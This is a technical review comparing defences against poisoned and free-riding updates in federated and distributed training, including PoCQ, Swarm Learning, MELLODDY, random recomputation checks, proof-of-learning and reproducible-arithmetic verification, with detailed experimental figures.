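Abed and colleagues compared PoCQ with other defences on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. They simulated 20 nodes, four of them hostile, for 50 rounds, and divided the classes unevenly between the nodes so that the data were non-IID. Each of the five runs used a different attack: random noise, reversed signs, the attack of Fang and colleagues, Min-Max, or *A Little Is Enough*. Together, the runs contained 20 attackers and 80 honest nodes.

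The table counts a node as excluded if the system removed or suspended it at any point. Mean accuracy also includes a run without attackers. The last three methods had access to all the updates when combining them and excluded no nodes.

| Method | Attackers excluded | Honest nodes excluded | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 8 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 76.83% |
| VBFL | 12 of 20 | 25 of 80 | 76.13% |
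| LBFL | 12 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 70.96% |
| Plain averaging | – | – | 74.91% |
| Trimmed mean | – | – | 73.95% |
| Krum | – | – | 45.97% |

PoCQ's clearest advantage is that it excluded far fewer honest nodes than VBFL or LBFL. Two-thirds of the nodes it excluded were attackers, compared with about a third for VBFL and just over a fifth for LBFL. All its exclusions in these runs were temporary, and none began after round 18. PoCQ also excluded fewer attackers than the other two, though its validators still test the updates of attackers that remain.

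The differences in accuracy are much less convincing. Undefended averaging came within two percentage points of PoCQ, so the attacks did little damage for a defence to prevent. PoCQ led VBFL by only 0.7 points, and another experiment gives reason to doubt that such a small gap is meaningful. When the attackers added very weak noise, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0005, PoCQ caught 2% of their updates and reached 74.65% accuracy, compared with 77.59% under no attack. Abed and colleagues argue that such weak noise is not what limits accuracy. In that case, something else, perhaps ordinary variation between runs, moved the result by nearly three points, about four times PoCQ's lead over VBFL. Otherwise, noise that PoCQ can't detect does some harm.

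Krum's poor result is due more to the data than to the attackers. Krum scored 44.20% at two noise levels, while plain averaging reached more than 74% at both. Krum returns a single participant's update, and when data are non-IID, no participant represents the whole group. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a simple example in which about half the workers hold −1 and the others hold +1. The average is close to 0, but Krum has to return −1 or +1. They also trained on MNIST with no attackers, a very uneven mix of digits, and data that differed between workers. Plain averaging reached 98.75%, but Krum reached only 89.90%.

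The choice can also depend on chance. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, a 2022 robustness study, tested Krum on brain scans from several medical centres with different scanners. Krum's best and worst runs ended 15 percentage points apart.

Abed and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and their version of VBFL seems to differ from the original. They describe its validators as retraining every submitted model on their own data before measuring its accuracy. In the algorithm that Chen and colleagues published, the validator trains only a model of its own for comparison, not the submitted ones. With IID data, VBFL detected none of the noisy updates in the tests by Abed and colleagues, who explain that retraining had repaired the noise before the validator measured accuracy. A validator following the original algorithm would have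 measured the drop in accuracy, so the difference could have affected the results.

The comparison also omits a central server running PoCQ's two tests, so it cannot show how much the committees contributed. It uses one dataset and a simulation on a single GPU, and independent researchers have not yet repeated it.

### Attackers who look more typical than honest nodes

PoCQ's results differ sharply between attacks, which its average does not show. Each cell of the next table gives the share of poisoned updates that the system rejected, followed by the share of honest updates that it rejected.

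| Attack | PoCQ | VBFL | LBFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.0% / 0.3% | 51.1% / 4.9% | 91.8% / 77.3% |
| Reversed signs | 91.0% / 0.0% | 68.6% / 7.8% | 92.3% / 79.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 7.5% / 4.6% | 0.0% / 10.1% | 0.0% / 75.8% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% / 0.7% | 25.0% / 7.8% | 96.4% / 77.8% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 7.8% | 7.7% / 72.6% |

PoCQ rejected more than 90% of the updates from attackers that did not try to hide, but almost none from those that did. It excluded eight attackers, presumably the four that added noise and the four that reversed signs. PoCQ also missed most of the evasive attacks' poisoned updates when the data was IID, rejecting 20% for the Fang attack, 6% for Min-Max and 2% for *A Little Is Enough*.

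LBFL appears to handle the Min-Max attack well, but it rejected about three-quarters of honest updates under every attack, and 81% with no attack. Under *A Little Is Enough*, it was nine times as likely to reject an honest update as a poisoned one.

The direction test has the same problem with this attack. Abed and colleagues found that the poisoned updates' cosine with the reference direction averaged 0.692, while that of honest updates averaged only 0.226. A validator that required a cosine of 0.7 to stop a typical poisoned update would therefore also reject most honest ones.

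This happens because each honest update contains a part that all participants share and a part that comes from one participant's data. The attackers start from an estimated average, in which the individual parts have largely cancelled out, and add a small bias. If the shared part has length a and the individual part has length b, and the two are at right angles, an honest update's cosine with the shared direction is

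$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

For this to equal 0.226, b must be about 4.3 times a. The attackers' bias of z standard deviations replaces b with zb. With z = 0.25, the cosine rises to about 0.68, close to the measured value. This model is rough because the real reference is the median of a few updates, not the exact shared direction. The attackers also submit identical updates, which pull the median towards them when a validator holds more than one.

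In the earlier version of the paper, PoCQ caught all 36 attackers across three datasets and excluded nine of 144 honest nodes. But all those attackers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the current version, PoCQ catches 93% of noisy updates at a standard deviation of 0.004, so the earlier test used noise 250 times as strong as PoCQ needs to catch most noisy updates.

Abed and colleagues argue that an attack weak enough to pass the norm test does little harm, because averaging absorbs it. This is plausible for independent noise, which tends to cancel out, but less so for the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, which biases updates consistently. Abed and colleagues acknowledge that the margin shrinks as the share of such attackers grows.

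### When half the nodes are hostile

The median is a safe reference only while most of the updates used to compute it are honest. Abed and colleagues repeated the two simpler attacks with 11 attackers among the 20 nodes instead of four.

With eight attackers reversing signs, the model still reached 77.6% accuracy, although PoCQ now rejected 11% of honest updates. With ten, accuracy fell to 13.2%, about what guessing among nine classes would give, and PoCQ rejected 96% of honest updates. The attackers' reversed updates agreed with one another and shifted the median toward them, which made the honest updates look reversed. The resulting suspensions removed most of the honest nodes from the group. A larger committee did not help, because its members came from the same population. With ten attackers, the accuracy of VBFL and LBFL also fell, to 18.6% and 4.7%.

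Random noise had no such effect. Even with 11 attackers, PoCQ rejected almost every noisy update and less than 1% of honest ones, and accuracy fell only from 77.2% to 73.1%. Each attacker's noise pointed in a different direction, so the attackers could not form a rival consensus. Validators also excluded from the reference anyone whose update they had rejected in the previous round.

Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ works as long as attackers control less than half the network. Their evidence for that limit comes from attacks that PoCQ can detect. Attackers who evade detection keep influencing the reference, so they may do serious damage with a smaller share of the network.

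### False votes and free riders

In a bad-mouthing attack, validators vote against honest updates to damage a rival's standing. Abed and colleagues simulated three, six and nine such validators among 20 nodes. PoCQ expelled every dishonest validator and no honest nodes, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%. Nine dishonest validators could outvote the honest members of many committees, but each had signed a vote that contradicted the published norms. If they had instead claimed that the updates failed the direction test, there would have been no such contradiction on the ledger.

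A combined attack, in which six nodes voted falsely while four others submitted updates made with the attack of Fang and colleagues, did more harm. PoCQ expelled the six false voters but none of the four poisoners, and it suspended four honest nodes. These removals, including the correct ones, left ten active nodes and so doubled the poisoners' share from 20% to 40%. Accuracy fell to 67.72%. If a validator's reference consists of five updates drawn at random, the chance that most of them are poisoned rises from 3% when the four poisoners are among 20 nodes to 26% when they are among ten.

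A free rider wants the finished model, or the reward for helping to train it, without doing the work. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) shows that the simplest method is to return the shared model unchanged, and that adding random changes can disguise this. An unchanged model gives an update of zero, which PoCQ's lower limit on update norms should catch. The ledger also exposes anyone who resubmits an old update or copies another participant's commitment, because the same hash appears twice.

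Abed and colleagues tested four free riders at a time:

| Method | Free riders removed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmit an old update | 4 of 4 | Repeated hash |
| Copy a current update | 4 of 4 | Repeated hash |
| Resubmit an old update with small changes | 2 of 4 | Low reputation |
| Copy a current update with small changes | 0 of 4 | None |

A small change to a copied update produces an entirely different hash but leaves the norms almost the same. Copying a current update this way should be difficult, because the free rider must see the update before committing to its own version, which would require a leak, an accomplice or a chance to commit late.

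The undetected copies did not noticeably reduce accuracy (77.20%, against 77.59% without an attack). But free riders would still collect the model and any reward, so accuracy is a poor measure of the harm. Copying can also damage the model if all the free riders copy the same participant, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a mimic attack. Because the copied update is honest, no test of that update can expose the attack. With five attackers among 25 workers and non-IID data, it reduced accuracy on MNIST to 64.27% under the coordinate-wise median and 37.33% under Krum, while plain averaging still reached 92.73%. Four mimics in PoCQ could also pull the median towards one hospital and make the others look unusual.

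### What the checks cost

PoCQ's tests are cheap because a validator computes only four norms, one for each layer of the image model, and one cosine for each update. Abed and colleagues measured the time per node and round:

| System | Testing updates | Everything except training |
|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 125 ms | 296 ms |
| LBFL | 253 ms | 308 ms |
| VBFL | 1,530 ms | 1,611 ms |

Training took about 3.6 seconds. PoCQ added about 8% to this and VBFL about 45%. The VBFL figure includes retraining that the original algorithm does not seem to require, which probably exaggerates the gap. PoCQ was hardly faster overall than LBFL, because it spent 171 ms checking signatures, compared with 55 ms for LBFL. In PoCQ, participants sign their commitments, revealed updates and votes, and the group needs those signatures to prove a violation later.

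On a real network, each round would also include a wait for the commitments and another for the updates. A slow hospital, or an attacker who commits and then never reveals its update, could hold up the others until a time limit expires. A simulation on a single GPU cannot measure that delay.

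## Swarm Learning and MELLODDY: ledgers among known institutions

Hospitals and drug companies that train a model together usually know who the other members are and can hold them to a contract. Swarm Learning, a system designed for hospitals, uses a ledger to admit members and coordinate their training. MELLODDY, a project of ten competing drug companies, aimed to record every operation on their data in a ledger. The published descriptions of both projects include no test for poisoned updates.

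### Swarm Learning: members take turns as the server

Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, object to the central server of ordinary federated learning because it concentrates power and makes the system less fault-tolerant. Their alternative uses a permissioned blockchain, where only authorised members can make entries. A new hospital enrols through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain), obtains the current model and trains it on its own data. At set intervals, the members exchange parameters and an elected leader merges them. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that Swarm Learning still has a central server, but the members elect it and the role passes between them during training.

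*Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer*, a study that used Hewlett Packard Enterprise's version of the system, describes an Ethereum blockchain that stores only synchronisation metadata. The hospitals' computers send the model weights to one another.

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained models to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung conditions. They used gene activity measurements of more than 16,400 blood samples from 127 clinical studies, as well as more than 95,000 chest X-rays. Models trained with Swarm Learning generally outperformed those trained at a single site and came close to those trained on pooled data. In one COVID-19 experiment using data from six medical centres, models trained at one centre failed on patients from the others, while the shared model succeeded. However, the researchers simulated the network by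 running 3 to 32 nodes on two servers, so the results show the medical benefit of combining data but not how the ledger would work between institutions that distrust each other.

The paper claims that the blockchain provides robust measures against dishonest participants, but its main text and methods report no experiment with poisoned updates. The measures it describes keep out unauthorised participants, but a hospital that has been admitted can still submit any parameters.

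The leader can merge parameters by taking their average, weighted average, median, minimum or maximum. The experiments used averages, which offer no protection against a single extreme update. The minimum and maximum are even worse, because one member can push every parameter as far down or up as it wants.

Real networks can be very small. The gastric cancer study and *SwarmMAP*, a 2026 project that classifies cell types, each had three members, too few for Castro and Liskov's protocol to tolerate even one dishonest member. Members also learn little from admission rules about the quality of a newcomer's data. Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026) report in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* that no earlier study had quantified the impact of an outside centre that wants to join.

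### What MELLODDY planned to record

MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery) ran from 2019 to 2022 and involved ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the models they trained to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies' data covered about 20 million compounds and more than 40,000 tests, and much of it was a trade secret. They trained a shared "trunk", and each company added a private "head" that made predictions for its own tests.

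The launch announcement, Kubermatic's *We Are Excited to Be in the Consortium Kicking Off MELLODDY* (2019), described plans for a private blockchain distributed across all ten companies, with no central authority. All partners would have to approve any communication between the ledger and the dispatcher that handled the shared model. This would give every company a veto, but a company could use it to block a poisoned update only if it had some way to recognise the poisoning.

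The software for this was Substra, which the French company Owkin built on Hyperledger Fabric, a framework for permissioned ledgers. *Substra* (Galtier and Marini, 2019) lists what the ledger stores. Every node has an identical copy of the ledger, which doesn't contain the data or models themselves.

| Item | Recorded on the ledger | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hash and the dataset it belongs to | Whether the labels are right |
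| Algorithm | Hash, storage address, owner and permissions | Whether the program leaks data |
| Training task | Data and algorithm used, hashes of the models before and after, who requested it | Whether the new model is harmful |
| Evaluation task | Model and test data used, who requested it | Whether the test data is representative |

The ledger also controls which training tasks each node runs. When a company requests a task, a smart contract checks whether the owners of the data, algorithm and starting model have permitted it. If they have, the task goes onto the ledger, and the node that holds the data runs it automatically.

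It is less clear who ran the ledger in practice. In Technology Networks' *Maximizing Drug Discovery Success With Machine Learning*, Galtier, the project coordinator, said the nodes would be the drug companies' servers. VentureBeat's report on the first runs, *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, described a ledger distributed across the companies. Owkin's *Federated learning in healthcare* (2021) likewise presents MELLODDY as a working example of a distributed ledger. But the technical paper by Oldenhof and colleagues says the component that assigned tasks could run centrally or on a distributed ledger, without specifying which the project used. Owkin managed the central account that combined the updates.

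Substra's developers later dropped the distributed mode. On 5 February 2024, they archived *hlf-k8s*, the code that set up Substra's Fabric network, and named 0.34.0 as the last version to use it. According to Substra's *Releases*, the next version, 0.35.0, removed mentions of the distributed mode from the documentation. Substra (2024) dates that version to 26 February. The developers gave no reason in either notice, so the change does not show that the ledger failed in MELLODDY or anywhere else. In standalone mode, Substra's task-assigning component keeps its records in an ordinary PostgreSQL database.

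### Why MELLODDY had no test for poison

Oldenhof and colleagues assume that every company will follow the protocol but might try to learn others' secrets from what it receives. They argue that companies have no real incentive to poison a model they need themselves, and cite earlier work in which manipulating the training data could harm the manipulator more than the others.

This argument is weaker if the attacker can do without the shared model. The typical improvement in classifying molecules was 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the companies' own models scored 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. A company that scored 0.70 would reach about 0.712 with the shared model. A company that sabotaged the shared model and went back to its own would lose only that 0.012, and one that planted a backdoor might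 lose even less.

The companies had some protection against a shared model that performed badly. For each prediction task, a company could compare the shared model with its own on separate data and use whichever did better. This would limit the damage from an attack that lowered accuracy, but it would not reveal who was responsible or expose a backdoor that the test data did not trigger.

Testing each update would have conflicted with the project's main concern, secrecy. In the risk analysis, an attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. The companies therefore masked their updates through secure aggregation, and an extra mask hid even the total from Owkin's server.

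The project relied on other safeguards against faulty or malicious software. An external firm audited the platform, and each company's security experts reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change before it went into use. These reviews protect the shared software but do not check the data a company feeds into it.

### What an audit trail adds

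An audit trail can help a group investigate damage to a shared model. Suppose the model gets worse after rounds 12, 19 and 27, and the ledger shows that only one hospital contributed to all three, so the others know whom to investigate. If the hospital has kept its files, an auditor can use the hashes on the ledger to confirm which data, program and starting model it used, and then repeat the training. A clearly different result suggests that the hospital altered its update. If the results match, the auditor still has to check the labels in the data against patient records.

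Every member holds the same record, so neither the accused hospital nor its accusers can produce an altered history. The group can use the record to enforce a contract, claim damages or expel the hospital, which cannot simply rejoin under a new identity. (A single operator can provide similar evidence with a tamper-evident log.) The poisoned update has already entered the model by then, so the group also needs a stored earlier version to restore.

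MELLODDY's privacy measures would have made such an investigation difficult. All ten companies had to contribute to every round, because otherwise a company could compare the totals before and after a rival joined or left and learn about that rival's compounds. A record of who contributed to each round therefore could not have identified a culprit. The updates were also masked, so investigators would have needed the companies to reveal their masks and open their data to an auditor.

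The prospect of an investigation can still deter attacks. Suppose that sabotage is worth G to a company, that being identified would cost it L, and that q is the chance of being identified. Sabotage pays only if

$$G > qL, \qquad q = \Pr(\text{noticed}) \times \Pr(\text{traced} \mid \text{noticed})$$

If G is €1 million and L is €20 million in damages and lost business, a 5% chance of being identified is enough to remove the expected profit. Suppose investigators can trace 30% of the attacks they notice. If they notice 90% of attacks that lower accuracy, q is 27%, and such attacks do not pay. If they notice only 10% of backdoors, q is 3%, and planting one still pays. An audit trail makes attacks easier to trace, but the group needs some other way to notice them.

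Known institutions have more to lose by cheating than anonymous participants, who may risk only a stake of tokens. But this deterrent does not prevent bad contributions from a hospital whose data is wrong by mistake or whose computers an outsider has taken over.

### Do these groups need a blockchain?

*Do you need a Blockchain?* (Wüst and Gervais, 2017) gives a procedure for deciding when a blockchain is worth using. A group does not need one if it has no shared information to store, if only one party writes that information, or if a trusted third party is always online to write it. Otherwise, a group that does not know all the writers may need an open blockchain like Bitcoin's. If the writers are known and trusted, an ordinary shared database will do. If they are known but untrusted, the group may need a permissioned blockchain, which can be public if outsiders must be able to verify the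 record and private if not.

The table applies the procedure to both projects.

| Question | Swarm Learning | MELLODDY |
|---|---|---|
| Is there shared information to store? | Yes: membership, leader, state of training | Yes: permissions, tasks, hashes |
| Are there several writers? | Yes, if several hospitals add blocks | Yes, if several companies add blocks |
| Is a trusted third party always available? | Often | Possibly Owkin |
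| Are all writers known? | Yes | Yes |
| Are all writers trusted? | Not by design | Yes, according to the risk analysis |
| Must the public verify the record? | No | No |

DSHR's Blog (2018) quotes definitions in which a writer is someone who can add blocks to the chain, while someone who only submits entries or audits them is a reader. By these definitions, if Owkin alone maintained the record for ten companies, there would be only one writer, and a blockchain would serve no purpose.

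Whether Swarm Learning needs a blockchain depends mostly on whether the hospitals can agree on a third party. Owkin notes that hospitals compete much less than drug companies and generally regard one another as trusted partners. A university or public health institute could then run the server, and the procedure would end without a blockchain. If the hospitals refuse any common operator and want protection against dishonest members, the procedure leads to a private permissioned blockchain, which Swarm Learning uses.

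MELLODDY's case for a ledger looks weaker than one would expect for ten rival companies. The companies let Owkin run the central aggregation, although masking meant they did not have to trust it with their updates. The risk analysis also assumed that everyone would follow the protocol. If that includes making honest entries, the companies could have shared an ordinary database. They did not trust one another with their secrets, but copying a record to every member does not by itself keep anything secret. Gerard (2018), in a critique also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?*, considers even this procedure too favourable to blockchains.

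The best argument for a ledger among rivals comes from the way Substra assigns work. Each node automatically runs the tasks that the ledger authorises, so whoever controls the ledger controls which programs run on every company's private data. An operator who could change permissions single-handedly might send a rival's node a program that hides trade secrets in the weights of the trained model, a risk that Galtier and Marini describe. If the companies control the permissions jointly, an operator needs their agreement to do this. A company that would otherwise refuse to join might accept these terms, and the others would gain the use of its data.

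The ledger can provide this protection only if it withstands a dishonest member. Before version 3.0, Hyperledger Fabric's service for ordering entries could not tolerate malicious machines. A company that ran part of this service could have disrupted the record, even if it could not forge the other members' approvals.

Drug companies sometimes accept a common operator, even a competitor. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026) reports that other companies can use some of Eli Lilly's models through a platform called TuneLab, in return for letting Lilly train those models on their data.

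## Recomputing or proving the training work

A group can routinely repeat participants' training while the model is still being trained, not just after it has been damaged. This tests whether a participant did the prescribed work, so it can expose poisoned updates that look normal. PoCQ rejected none of the updates made with *A Little Is Enough* in its non-IID test. Anyone who repeated the attackers' training would have got different numbers from the ones submitted, but they would have needed the attackers' data to do so.

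### Random checks by other participants

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, avoided this problem by training on public data. Their protocol uses neither a blockchain nor a central server. It assumes that every participant has the whole dataset and that fewer than half are dishonest.

At each step, a public random seed determines which examples each participant must use. Each participant computes a gradient from its examples, splits it into as many parts as there are participants and publishes a hash of each part. It then sends each part to a different participant. With 16 participants, the fifth participant receives the fifth part of every gradient, combines the 16 parts and returns the result to the group.

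The rule for combining them is CenteredClip, which Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed. It limits how far any one value can pull the result. If the participants send values g_i for one parameter, the result v satisfies

$$\sum_i (g_i - v)\,\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{|g_i - v|}\right\} = 0$$

where τ is the limit. With τ = 0.1, the values 0.10, 0.12 and −3.22 give 0.06. The honest values lie 0.04 and 0.06 above this result, and the rule counts the hostile one as only 0.1 below it. A plain average would give −1.00.

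Attackers could still do serious damage by pushing the model in the same direction at every step, so the group also runs random checks. Each participant publishes a hash of a random number and reveals the number once everyone has published a hash. The combined numbers decide who checks whom. The group can ban anyone who refuses to reveal a number, which stops an attacker from rejecting draws until it gets a convenient one. In PoCQ and Biscotti, by contrast, a block builder can keep rejecting committees until it gets one that suits it.

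Each chosen validator repeats another participant's calculation instead of doing its own. If the hashes of the two results differ, the validator accuses that participant, and everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false. Honest participants don't need to vote, because they all have the same public evidence and reach the same answer independently.

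A participant could also return a false combination of the parts it received. To detect this, the participants use a random direction that nobody knows until the results have been committed. Each participant publishes the dot product of this direction and its clipped difference from the result. These numbers must add up to zero. If participants lie about them to hide a false result, a validator can find the lie by recomputing their gradients.

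Some violations leave no public evidence, such as when one participant refuses to send data to another. The victim can then remove the offender, but must also leave. Attackers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If 7 of 16 participants are hostile and one of them uses the rule to remove an honest participant, 6 of the remaining 14 are hostile, so the hostile share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

### How quickly the checks catch a cheat

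With two validators among 16 participants, the group checks each participant with a probability of about 2/16, or 0.125, per round. If every check exposes cheating, the probability of catching someone who cheats in all of r rounds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^r$$

The probability of catching the cheat within ten rounds is about 74%. It takes eight rounds on average to catch the cheat, and 23 rounds to reach a probability of 95%.

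Attackers are less likely to be caught if some validators are their accomplices. If 7 of the 16 participants are hostile, only 9 of the 15 who might check a given attacker are honest. The probability of an honest check drops to 7.5% per round, and the probability of catching the attacker within ten rounds drops to 54%. An attacker who cheats only once has a 92.5% chance of escaping, so the group still needs CenteredClip to limit the damage each time someone cheats.

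An attacker that cheats less often is caught later, but each attempt is no less likely to be detected. Whether it cheats in every round or every tenth round, the group catches it on about its thirteenth attempt on average.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, 7 of them hostile. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps and then attacked at once. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough for the model to recover from every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. In most runs, the group banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. When nobody attacked, accuracy after 25,000 steps was within 0.6% of ordinary training.

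They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on text from Wikipedia. In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines were hostile and four validators served at each step. The group banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with its normal progress after about 150 steps. However, they ran this test only once for each of two attacks, reversed signs and large updates in a random direction. They left *A Little Is Enough* out of the language experiments because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step.

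The defence added little to the time per step. In the 16-machine language experiment, clipping took less than 4% of each step even during an attack, and checking used one of the 16 machines. The other defences that Gorbunov and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 relied on a trusted server and failed against most attacks, but that server only combined updates. A server that also recomputed randomly chosen gradients should catch the same cheats as this defence.

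### Making newcomers work for trust

An open group also has to stop banned attackers from returning under new names. Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers compute gradients and publish the hashes, while the group leaves their updates out of the model. A newcomer earns trust only after randomly chosen validators have approved a set number, T, of its gradients. The group bans a newcomer for one missing or false hash, even after it has become trusted. The group accepts at most one newcomer on probation for every two trusted participants.

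This makes influence depend on computing power instead of the number of identities. Suppose T is 10 and an attacker has one computer that can do the work of one participant. If the attacker splits the work equally between two identities, each has the correct gradient only half the time and passes all ten checks with a probability of about 0.001. The attacker does much better by running one identity honestly.

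A banned attacker can always rejoin as a newcomer, but it must first work honestly through a probation period. With two validators and 7 hostile participants out of 16, passing ten honest checks would take about 142 steps on average. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend making the probation long enough for the model to recover from the previous attack. They describe the newcomer rule as a heuristic, and their convergence proofs do not cover it. Attackers can also save some computing power by approving one another's work without checking it, so their share of the total must stay somewhat below half.

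### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Random checks during training require other participants to be present at every step. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a record that a verifier can check after a participant has trained alone. The participant saves the model at regular intervals, along with the order of the examples, hashes of the data and the training settings. The participant then encrypts the record for the verifier and can put it on a public ledger to prove when the record existed.

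The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, as they should at the beginning of training. For each pass through the data, it then picks the largest changes between saved models and repeats those stretches of training. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest steps tend to be small and a forged record is likely to contain jumps.

One of their experiments trained ResNet-20, an image model with about 270,000 parameters, for 200 passes of 390 steps each. If the participant saved this model every 39 steps, the record would contain 2,000 copies and take up about 2.2 GB. A verifier who repeated one 39-step stretch from each pass would redo a tenth of the training.

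If the data is private, the participant can publish only the hashes and show the verifier the examples it asks for. But a verifier that repeats a random tenth of every pass would see practically the whole dataset over 200 passes. The chance that it never sees a given example is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion.

Honest repetitions of the training don't match exactly, which is the scheme's central difficulty. When Jia and colleagues repeated the entire ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the distance between the two final models was 0.955 times the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step at a time kept the error to about 0.001 on the same scale. The verifier must therefore repeat short stretches and accept any result within a set tolerance.

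Zhang and colleagues later showed that an attacker could use this tolerance to pass off a fabricated record as genuine. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the attack worked only with lenient settings, which the verifier could tighten. They then developed attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. These attacks exploit both the tolerance and the fact that the verifier predictably checks the largest changes, so an attacker can influence which parts of the record it examines.

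An unpredictable choice, like the shared random draw of Gorbunov and colleagues, would address the second weakness. The tolerance is harder to fix because nobody has a precise model of how much honest runs should differ. Fang, Jia and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

### Getting the same bits on different computers

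Verifiers need a tolerance only because honest computers often produce slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 gives the same result. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 16,777,218.

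Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums between many parallel units. Different GPU models split them differently, so their results can differ in the last digit, which is enough to produce an unrelated hash. This also affects the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, in which a mismatched hash leads to a ban. Their language experiment used the same type of GPU in all 16 machines. In a group with mixed hardware, an honest participant could fail the check.

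*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry in a set order. The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Model | Parameters | GPU | Extra time |
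|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama 1B | 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama 1B | 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama 8B (fine-tuning) | 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one GPU at a time, but developers usually train large models at lower precision on many GPUs. Arun and colleagues describe an alternative by Srivastava and colleagues, who compute at higher precision, round the results and record the doubtful rounding decisions so that a verifier can copy them. With this method, training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and produced 18 MB of rounding data per step. Arun and colleagues object that the method assumes, without any guarantee, that rounding errors never spread beyond the extra digits.

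Theorists are also looking for ways to check work without requiring exact agreement. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies interactive proofs for calculations that are only approximately correct.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

With exact arithmetic, a referee can settle a dispute about a long training run by repeating a tiny part of it. Verde, developed mainly by researchers at the company Gensyn, applies this idea to machine learning. A client gives the same training task to two or more providers and accepts their results if they match. Otherwise, at least one provider is wrong, and the referee looks for the first point where the providers disagree.

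Suppose two providers have each run 8,000 steps and saved a hash of the model every 400 steps. The referee finds that the hashes match up to step 2,400 but differ at step 2,800. Both providers rerun those 400 steps and send 20 new hashes, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. They rerun these and identify the first disputed step. Each provider has repeated only 420 steps, or about 5% of the work.

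A single step of a large model is still too much for a small computer to repeat, so the providers next send hashes describing each operation in the step, such as a matrix multiplication, along with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the descriptions differ. It can detect a wrong operation or input from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. It needs to repeat the operation only when the providers agree on the inputs and disagree on the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

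The client gets the correct result if the referee and at least one provider are honest. Verde would therefore reject a false result from two colluding providers out of three, which a majority vote would accept. If 30% of the available providers are hostile and the client picks three at random, the chance that all three are hostile is 2.7%, compared with a 21.6% chance of a hostile majority on Biscotti's smallest committee. Three hostile providers can agree on a false result, leaving no dispute for the referee to settle.

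This protection requires at least two providers to each do all the training work. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total cost, including RepOps, is less than ten times that of ordinary training. A program on a blockchain could act as the referee, but Ethereum has no built-in support for the fractional numbers used in training, a problem Arun and colleagues leave to future work. The providers and the referee also need access to the training data, so Verde suits a client who wants to rent computers but not a hospital that wants to keep its records private.

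### Proving the work without showing the data

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either. This method needs neither a second provider nor anyone to repeat the training.

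Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed product C, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes three million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the test. Proof systems use more complex tests of this kind on numbers that the verifier never sees. The random-direction check of Gorbunov and colleagues uses a similar principle.

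Arun and colleagues estimate that a prover must do at least 10,000 times as much work to produce a proof as to run the program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is especially demanding to prove because it consists of a long series of steps that depend on one another and often involve randomness.

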